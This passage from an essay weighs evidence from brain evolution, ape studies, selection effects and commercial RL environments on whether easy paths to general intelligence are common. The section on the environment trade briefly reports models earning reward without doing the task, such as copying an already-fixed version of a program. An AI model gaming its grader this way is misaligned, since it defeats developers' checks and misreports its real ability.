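González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to avoid correlations altogether by calculating what size of brain ought to evolve. Their model follows a female from birth. At each age she has a limited supply of energy, which her genes divide between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and skills bring in more energy by overcoming challenges. The challenges come in four kinds:

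- ecological, where she works alone against nature;
- cooperative, where she and a partner work against nature;
- competition between individuals;
- competition between groups, where two partners face another two.

González-Forero and Gardner took their figures for how much energy the brain and body need mainly from published measurements, then solved the model for many mixtures of challenges. The mixture that came closest to an adult human had 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals.

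These percentages describe what the simulated females spent their time on, so the 30% for cooperation doesn't mean that cooperation produced 30% of the human brain. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because a female with a skilled partner could rely on the partner's brain instead of growing a larger one herself. Competition between groups usually made brains smaller too, and only the ecological challenges drove growth to human size.

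The arms races that the social hypothesis relies on occurred in some runs but didn't last. As rivals became cleverer, getting food became so hard that a large brain no longer gained as much energy as it used, and the females put their energy into early reproduction instead. This may have little bearing on competition between artificial agents. An agent in hide-and-seek doesn't have to obtain the energy its neural network uses, so the constraint that stopped the arms races in the model is missing.

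The model also produced human-sized brains only when the benefits of learning new skills didn't diminish quickly; otherwise, brains stayed small. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might keep those benefits high, since a young person surrounded by skilled adults always has more to learn. But the model doesn't include culture, and McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, calls the connection speculative. So the result counts against the social hypothesis but leaves the cultural one open.

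González-Forero and Gardner could adjust three independent proportions and choose between two shapes for the returns to skill to match just two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass, so the close match to humans is weaker evidence than it seems. The same settings also gave roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood, which is better evidence because those ages had not been fitted. The results were less accurate for brain growth in early childhood.

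In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) revised the model to follow evolution step by step from ancestors with australopithecine-sized brains. He concludes that selection favoured having more mature ovarian follicles late in development and never directly favoured larger brains. In his model, brain size rose because the genetic changes that increased the number of follicles also increased brain size.

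The model shows no direct selection for the brain largely because of how it defines success. Fertility depends only on follicles, and the chance of survival is constant, so selection can act directly only on follicles. Intelligence still helps reproduction indirectly, because the brain brings in the energy that later grows the follicles.

The revision's more important result for environment design is that, under the conditions that led to human-sized brains, a lineage had to start with genes for a large body, or its brain could shrink instead. The same environment led to very different results from different starting points, as Ngo's account of training would predict. González-Forero accepts that his model shows how the human brain could have evolved, not that it did evolve this way. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) proposes choosing between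 rival models of this kind by how well they reproduce the growth and evolution of several extinct human species.

### What brain size leaves out

Nearly all this evidence uses brain size in place of intelligence, because skulls survive as fossils and we can't test extinct species, but brain size is a poor substitute. A leaf-eater's small brain may have more to do with its gut than with how hard its life is. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours and has about three times as many neurons, but Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014) that nearly 98% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. A crow's brain weighs less than 20 grams, yet Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a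 tube.

Brain size also doesn't measure how widely an animal can apply what it learns. The number of parameters in a neural network has the same limitation, since a very large network can be trained to play only Go.

### The same home for a child and a chimpanzee

Over millions of years, our ancestors' environment selected for brains that could learn in certain ways, and in each lifetime it gave those brains something to learn. If learning within a lifetime were enough to produce human intelligence, another ape brought up in a human home should become much more like a human.

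Several families tried raising a chimpanzee like a human child. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald for nine months. Gua was ahead of Donald in some ways at first, but she never spoke, and Donald began to copy her barks. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki from infancy in the late 1940s. They reported in *The Intellectual Development of a Home-Raised Chimpanzee* (1951) that she kept up with children of her age on many tasks that needed no words. After years of training she could say about four words.

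A chimpanzee's mouth and throat are badly suited to speech, so Viki's four words may understate what she understood. *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (Savage-Rumbaugh et al., 1993) avoided this problem by testing comprehension. Kanzi, a bonobo who had picked up symbols as an infant by watching people teach his adoptive mother, carried out 72% of 660 spoken requests correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Many of the requests were too unusual for him to have guessed from habit. A human environment can therefore draw out abilities that wild apes never show. But the girl was still early in her development, and no ape has gone on to read books or do algebra.

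In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half to find out more precisely where children and apes differ. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and choosing tools, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68%. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution, the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. When an adult showed them how to open a tube with a reward inside, the children tended to copy the method, while the apes tended to bite or pull at the tube.

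Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special ability to learn from others, which gives them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge. But the children and apes were not compared on quite equal terms. The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that humans tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species, and that the children had grown up in families while most of the apes had grown up in sanctuaries. The two-year-olds had also spent two years with people who pointed things out and named them. Home-raised apes had some of these advantages, but there were only a handful of such apes.

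The results suggest that living among knowledgeable people greatly helps a learner that is already good at learning from them, and helps other learners much less. Neither the learner nor the environment seems to be enough by itself. A network trained from random parameters in a simulation would have to acquire both the ability to learn and the knowledge in one process, without millions of years of selection beforehand.

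### From evolution to simulation

Human evolution still seems encouraging for designers. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that if a blind process produced general intelligence, deliberate engineering should be able to do it too. Hahm (2022), in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, draws the practical conclusion that simulations built on principles from nature could evolve increasingly intelligent systems.

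Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution directly. They assumed $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and a billion years of evolution simulated in one year. Their estimate ranges from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs, though their inputs seem to give about $10^{34}$ at the lower end. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed $10^{16}$ operations per second.

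A designer could avoid much of the work evolution did. Evolution was not directed toward intelligence, so much of it went into immune systems and cell chemistry, and it kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best simulation would closely resemble nature. It could leave out most of physics and reward abstract reasoning more directly, with problems that gradually get harder. They can't say how much computation this would save, but suggest it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

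Leaving things out is only safe if the designer knows which ones mattered. Ngo lists some traits of humans and their surroundings that may have helped:

- large groups, and the need to coordinate during hunts;
- the calories in meat, especially cooked meat;
- sexual selection, including the possibility of infidelity;
- a long childhood with attentive parents;
- the benefits of teaching and of catching people who break norms;
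- nimble fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses.

He calls the list incomplete. If general intelligence needed most of these at once, a simulation that reproduced only two or three might not produce it, but the list is less worrying if any few would do. Nobody has been able to test this by rerunning human evolution with one item removed, the way Lenski and colleagues reran evolution in their digital populations with simpler functions removed.

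### Enlarging other animals' brains

Instead of that test, Ngo offers a thought experiment in which any given species gets as many neurons as a human has, without its brain becoming heavier or using more energy. Its body stays the same, humans are kept away, and only its brain evolves for about a hundred million years. Nearly every species would become smarter at what it already does, because its present brain is a compromise between intelligence and energy use. Ngo asks how many would eventually do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws.

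Ngo expects that most species would not evolve general intelligence, though many should if the environments that lead to it are common. Some animals live too much alone to benefit from communication, and others have no use for tools because they cannot hold them. Others might soon exploit their neighbours so successfully that more intelligence would not help them. Ngo also notes that even social animals have not evolved rudimentary languages, which suggests that language is advantageous less often than we might think.

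The experiment usefully separates the demands of an environment from the burden of having a brain. It also resembles training, where a designer can give an agent a large network without burdening the agent. But its answer is a guess, and someone who expects intelligence to evolve easily could guess differently. A hundred million years is enough time for large changes, since the ancestors of humans and elephants were both small, unremarkable mammals about that long ago.

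The fact that elephants haven't become generally intelligent tells us very little about what general intelligence requires. They live long, form close societies, have huge brains and can handle objects with their trunks, and for a long time they lived in much the same places as our ancestors. When a reader summarised Ngo's argument as being that elephants had all these advantages and still didn't become generally intelligent, Ngo replied that it depends on the claim that they *wouldn't* have done so, however long they had. Some species had to be first, and whichever it was would have found that the others hadn't got there yet.

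### Why our own existence proves so little

Ngo's reply is an instance of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anybody to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom set out two possibilities. In the non-hard case, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the hard case, it needs such extraordinary luck that only one planet with life in $10^{1000}$ ever produces it. In both cases, every intelligent species will look back and find that its own planet succeeded. The observation has probability 1 either way, so it leaves the odds where they were:

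$$\frac{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{we evolved})}{P(\text{non-hard}\mid\text{we evolved})}=\frac{P(\text{hard})}{P(\text{non-hard})}\times\frac{1}{1}$$

Human evolution proves that an environment can produce general intelligence, but not that such environments are common or that a designer who copied ours would succeed, even after a million attempts.

Some philosophers reject the step that sets both probabilities to 1. Suppose ten people will exist if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you find that you are one of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for the larger group, so tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads.

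If you start out thinking the hard and non-hard cases equally likely for evolution, then on the self-indication assumption you should end up thinking the non-hard case about $10^{1000}$ times as likely as the hard one, because it contains that many more planets with observers like us. The selection effect then hardly matters. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that somebody who reasoned this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case was false, even if all the biological evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. They don't decide between the assumptions, and go on to examine what the fossil and animal record can show on the more cautious one.

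### Octopuses, crows and the missing last step

Any intelligent species will find that its own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, however unlikely that was. Other branches of life need not have evolved the same things, so if they did, those things are probably not very hard to evolve.

The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and use deception to hide food from thieves. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, compare well with the great apes in intelligence. Learning, memory and tool use therefore developed several times from simple beginnings, in the sea, in the air and on land, which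 is evidence that many environments on Earth favor these abilities and that evolution can produce them.

Shulman and Bostrom list several gaps in this inference. An octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human level, just as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects. All these animals also inherited their neurons from the same ancestral worm, which may have been the product of a very rare event. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

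The largest gap in the evidence from convergent evolution concerns human-level intelligence, which only the human lineage has reached. With a single case, convergence can't show that the final step to human level is easy. The absence of other cases doesn't show that the step is hard either, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction, and no other human species survives.

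Timing gives some further information. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Suppose intelligence requires $n$ such steps in order, each with a small and constant chance of happening. On the rare planets that complete them all, the steps fall at roughly random moments in the habitable period. The chance that all of them fall within the first fraction $f$ is then $f^n$. Earth may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and we appeared with about 1.1 billion left, so $f$ is 0.8:

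| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

The evolutionary record is consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with a hundred. By the same reasoning, two of them are unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps in all, the chance is under 1%. One hard step could still have occurred in that period, and it could be the one that a designer most needs to reproduce.

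The timing argument would also fail to reveal one kind of difficulty. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear is usually a poor one that can never be extended to human level. Animals with that design would fill every niche and leave no room for a better one. The few planets that happened to start with the right design would show no unusual delay. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could also get stuck with a poor design, though people are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again.

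## Whether easy paths to general intelligence are common

We know that at least one environment has led to general intelligence, but because of the observation selection effect, our own existence is poor evidence that many others would. Ngo's case for the hard-paths hypothesis also draws on how training works. Apart from the history of misjudged games, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training makes a model good at whatever earns it good feedback.
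2. The feedback comes from particular tasks, and no designer can include more than a small part of what a general intelligence should be able to do.
3. Nobody knows whether regularisation or a wide variety of tasks can make up for what is missing.
4. So environments that lead readily to general intelligence may be rare.

Our ignorance about regularisation and variety doesn't show that suitable environments are rare, but it should make us less confident that they are common. Ngo called the hypothesis only plausible and said he was very uncertain.

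### What feedback leaves open

Ngo points out that large networks can memorise even random feedback, but random feedback contains no rule to find. When feedback does follow a rule, training may settle on that rule even if a memorised list would score slightly better, as happened in the regression experiment.

The claim that feedback comes from particular tasks is harder to rebut. A designer can't reward a model for doing well on tasks outside its training, because rewarding it on a task makes that task part of its training. The closest alternative is to draw new tasks constantly and reward quick learning on each, as DeepMind did with AdA, but this teaches only the kind of learning that helps with tasks from the same generator. Ngo compares generalizing to new tasks with the familiar problem of generalizing to new data from the same source, but expects it to be much harder in practice because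 the new tasks are so different.

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, usually by favouring simpler solutions. In the lever rooms, a small penalty for each bit of memory used would make the rule score higher than a long list of codes, but the rule would still open only lever rooms.

Regularisation might have more effect when the tasks are varied. Suppose each family of tasks has its own narrow rule of 20,000 bits, and a general learner that could work out all these rules takes 500,000 bits. The general learner is smaller than the separate rules combined once there are more than 25 families. If it took 500 million bits, the designer would need more than 25,000 families. Nobody knows the real figures, and the easy-paths hypothesis depends partly on them. Ngo suggests that the limited storage capacity of DNA may have put a similar pressure on animals.

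Even if the general learner is the policy that needs the fewest resources, gradient descent may not reach it. Each narrow rule earns reward as soon as the network acquires it, while a partly formed general learner may earn none. Shah described this problem, in which the steepest slope leads towards a narrow system.

### The first replies

One commenter on Ngo's post objected that algorithms and computing power, rather than environments, limited AI research in 2020. The commenter argued that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a correct simulator, and that hundreds more Atari games would not have fixed agents' poor performance at *Montezuma's Revenge*. The text for GPT-3 was also easy to collect, and training ended before the model had seen all of it once.

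Ngo replied that slow progress on existing tasks doesn't show whether better tasks would bring researchers closer to AGI. He admitted that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades. As a test, he asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power. If not, environments would become the limit on progress unless somebody worked on them in the meantime.

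Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that evolving language poses a chicken-and-egg problem. There is no point in putting ideas into sounds unless somebody is trying to extract them, or in listening for ideas unless somebody is expressing them. Byrnes suspected that problems like this are why evolution took so long to produce human intelligence. An AI system trained on human text doesn't face them, since the language already exists. Ngo agreed and edited his post to say so.

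Byrnes and Ngo disagreed about why GPT-3 fell short of general intelligence. Byrnes blamed its architecture and expected a better kind of network, trained on the same text, to become an AGI. Ngo suspected that the problem was the task. If a network could predict text very well without reasoning, the task might not require much reasoning, and a different network might not learn to reason from it either. Shah broadly agreed with Ngo but did not rule out that larger networks of the same kind would learn to reason. Shah also wrote that the hard-paths hypothesis had been a central reason he expected AGI later than many colleagues did, and that GPT-3's breadth had moved him towards thinking the environment wouldn't be too hard to design. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence in that direction.

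Later events mostly support Ngo on this point. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that language models answering without extended reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in pretraining. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, trace the recent wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Developers got much better reasoning by changing the feedback and kept the same basic type of network.

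But this is also some evidence for easy paths, because mathematics problems with known answers are among the easiest environments to build. If reinforcement learning mainly drew out abilities the models already had, as some experiments suggest, then they had learned more about reasoning from predicting text than Ngo supposed.

### Human text as a training environment

Although human text isn't an environment in the strict sense, we can still ask how learnable it is and what it demands.

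Text is very easy to learn from because every token gives the model a graded score. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, seeing that token provides 3 bits of information, and a page of 1,000 such tokens provides 3,000. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit on average, however long the attempt took, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. The difference is enormous even though many of the bits in text are useless, since they only show which of two synonyms the writer chose.

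What text demands is less clear. There is too much of it to memorise, and much of it is hard to predict without understanding the subject. It also contains reports of experiments, so a model can read what happened when somebody jammed the needle of a gauge. However, the reward for reasoning may be small. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 1,000 depends on a calculation, and that doing the calculation raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss then falls by

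$$\frac{\ln 0.9-\ln 0.1}{1000}\approx 0.0022$$

out of a total of perhaps 2. A model can reduce its loss much more by learning grammar and common facts, so gradient descent is likely to learn those first. This would help explain why GPT-3 was fluent but arguably couldn't reason.

Text also gives a learner many things that a bare simulator doesn't, including descriptions of goals, tools, plans, mistakes and corrections in nearly every field of human activity. The designers of XLand had to decide which objects and rules to include, but a developer who pretrains on text can use nearly all of it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made this point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called text the world as people have projected it onto writing, and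 said that a main strength of pretraining is that nobody has to think hard about which data to include.

The text that language models are trained on exists only because billions of generally intelligent people have lived and many of them wrote things down. The models' success therefore shows that a fairly easy path to broad ability exists in a world that already contains general intelligence. That is enough for a company that wants a capable model, but we can't infer from it how common easy paths are among worlds without such minds. Physics World quotes the DeepMind researcher David Silver making a similar complaint to an audience in Heidelberg. He said that supplying the knowledge humans already have doesn't answer the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

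### Learning from experience again

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human data also limits how far a model can go. They suggest that an agent that learned to reason from the writings of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by testing ideas against the world, and an agent that can't do this will only repeat what people already believe.

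This is a strong argument against pure imitation, but a weaker one against a model that can calculate or combine facts that no one person had all known. Old books contain observations as well as theories, and a good enough reasoner might work out a better theory from the same observations.

Silver and Sutton describe three eras of AI. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning agents mastered Go, StarCraft II and many other games, but never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. In the era of human data, models became broad but largely lost the ability to discover things for themselves. In the coming era of experience, they expect agents to combine breadth with discovery by learning from the results of their own actions over months or years. For example, if a user asks for help getting fitter, a network could turn the user's heart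 rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then adjust that reward when the user is dissatisfied.

The paper's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which shows that practice can go far beyond human examples when a perfect checker is available. But it only does mathematics, so it is not evidence that learning from experience produces broad abilities.

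Silver and Sutton have spent decades on reinforcement learning and have reason to defend it, so their verdict on the era of simulation is good evidence that the usual simulators did not lead to general intelligence. They largely propose letting agents act in the real world instead of in simulations. This removes the need to design a world but brings back the slowness that led developers to use simulations. They acknowledge, for example, that even a very clever agent cannot speed up a drug trial.

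They also repeat the hypothesis that maximising a single reward could be enough for intelligence, with a footnote saying that the environment may include interaction with humans. Including humans makes the hypothesis easier to believe but less informative, because an agent that became intelligent by talking to people would have had access to their general intelligence all along. A squirrel that became intelligent by burying nuts, by contrast, would show that general intelligence can arise where there was none before.

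### The trade in environments

Since 2025, AI companies have been building and buying very large numbers of environments for language models. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that supply them. A typical product is a copy of a real website or program, such as a spreadsheet, with a set of tasks and an automatic grader. Suppliers usually charge between $200 and $2,000 per task. Copying a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the workplace chat program Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

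At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, if none of it were spent on the environments. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so training on that many tasks would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

The tasks cost less than the computing, but good ones are hard to produce in bulk. The interviewees worried most about models that earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug in a program may look up a later version where the bug is already fixed. One researcher complained that many environments are useless because people have an AI system throw together a buggy copy of a website. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and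 one suggestion was to drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

AI agents now do much of the work of building simulated environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,000 environments, each with its own code and database, for activities such as shopping, finance and travel. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek uses one agent to set up the files and tests for a task and remove anything that would give away the answer. Several other agents attempt the task, and another inspects their attempts for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also collects cases where its models have failed its employees and turns them into new environments, so it can train against those weaknesses.

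Some of the resulting skill carries over to other tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports an experiment in which the company took a model that had learned from examples and trained it further by reinforcement learning, using only tasks that AI had written. The model improved substantially on three separate tests of tool use. The training tasks were not trivial, since the best commercial models solved at most 62% of a sample of 50. But the tests and the training tasks both involved calling software tools, so the skill may have carried over only to fairly similar tasks. Huang and colleagues cite earlier projects in which training on a mixture of websites, simulated households, tools and programming also helped with tasks outside the mixture. They add that most methods for adjusting tasks to the learner still need either answers that a program can check or people to check the tasks.

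Developers believe that environments now limit progress. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) states that further gains in agents require capable models and high-quality environments with reliable checks, and the company has released some of its own environments. This supports Ngo's forecast that environments would become a bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that easy paths are rare, because companies choose environments for commercial reasons. One founder told Barber and Denain that the companies look for work that is valuable and easy to measure. Nobody has searched as hard for environments that would make a model more general.

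### Trained for the test

Sutskever thinks the way companies choose training environments may explain why current models do very well on hard tests yet fail at ordinary tasks. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He has heard that every company has teams producing new environments, and he suspects that these teams take ideas from the tests they want the next model to do well on. If skill carries over poorly to other tasks, this would produce high test scores and disappointing work.

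Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so.

The comparison mixes up talent and practice. Anyone who does very well after 100 hours must be talented, and that talent could explain the better career even if long practice does no harm. The example supports Chollet's view that skill is better evidence of intelligence when it took little practice to acquire, but it gives no reason to think the first student would have become a better programmer by practising less.

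Sutskever mainly blames the learning method, because he thinks models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anybody scoring each manoeuvre. He said evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent and which people also learn well. He infers that people have a better way of learning. This doesn't quite follow, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space. Sutskever declined to explain what he thinks the better method is. He also isn't a neutral judge, because his company's strategy relies on finding an alternative to the usual approach.

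If he is right, general intelligence may be hard for today's networks to reach in almost any environment, while a better learner might reach it easily in environments that already exist. Building thousands more would be an expensive way to compensate for a poor learner. He also doubts that self-play, the most popular alternative, would help much. He said that competition between agents is good for developing skills such as negotiation and strategy, but too narrow for developing the rest.

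### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge

In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation made a similar claim about the models themselves. It argued that reasoning models can automate work in a field only if the underlying model knows enough about the field and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It concluded that a model's ability to reason, unlike a human's, is tied to its knowledge. Progress would then depend on which fields companies were willing to pay for, because collecting knowledge and building tools to check answers is expensive.

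The contrast with people seems overstated. Chess masters also rely heavily on what they know, and a good lawyer can't reason well about protein folding without learning some biology. People do seem to need less knowledge before they can start reasoning about something new, but that is a difference of degree.

Evidence from later in 2026 also counts against the claim. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require no specialised knowledge, yet the best models' scores on them rose steeply between March and September. Perhaps developers had trained the models on many similar games, but no public evidence settles this. The part of the claim about feedback has held up better, because players can tell when they have completed a level. A fairer test of that part would use work whose quality is hard to check, such as choosing a research topic.

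GPT-6 Astra, one of these models, also made progress in NetHack and Craftax, so its abilities are far broader than those of Deep Blue or AlphaZero. If hard paths were the rule even for networks pretrained on human text, we would expect reinforcement learning to have produced models that were excellent at programming contests and poor at most other things. The strongest models are uneven, but not that narrow. This is good evidence for easy paths from a pretrained network, but very little evidence about networks that start from random parameters.

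### Rare paths or expensive coverage

The trade in training environments may seem to support the hard-paths hypothesis, since a truly general learner shouldn't need to practice on a separate copy of every office program. It resembles the building of expert systems in the 1980s, when companies paid specialists to spell out their knowledge as rules. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) similarly argues that if developers were close to a humanlike learner, training models in advance to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel would be doomed.

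But companies might build these environments even if they had such a learner. Each person has to learn Excel separately, whereas a company can train a model once and copy it, so it would save money by teaching common skills in advance. General intelligence doesn't remove the need for practice either, since doctors have it and still train for years.

A more useful measure is how much training each new field of work takes after the model has learned others. Suppose that a model needs 1,000 tasks to master a field. If nothing carries over, every field takes 1,000 tasks. If each field the model masters reduces the number needed for the next one by 1%, the number needed for field $n$ is $1000\times0.99^{\,n-1}$:

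| Fields mastered | Total tasks, nothing carries over | Total tasks, 1% saving per field | Tasks for the latest field, with the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 39,500 | 611 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 86,600 | 135 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 99,300 | 7 |

By the 500th field, the second model learns new work from a few examples and could reasonably be called general. But after 50 fields, both developers have bought tens of thousands of tasks, and someone who saw only their spending would struggle to tell them apart. The large number of environments built since 2025 is compatible with either model.

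The real numbers would be harder to interpret than these. Developers began with mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so later fields may take more tasks even if much of what a model has learned carries over. DeepSeek builds some of its environments from its models' failures, which selects for the tasks the models do worst on. Better builders and cheaper AI labour can also reduce the cost of a new field without any change in how well the model learns. To separate these effects, a developer would have to set aside some fields at the start, train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 others, and count how many tasks each copy then needed in the reserved fields. Companies rarely disclose which environments they train on, so outsiders can't separate the effects using published results.
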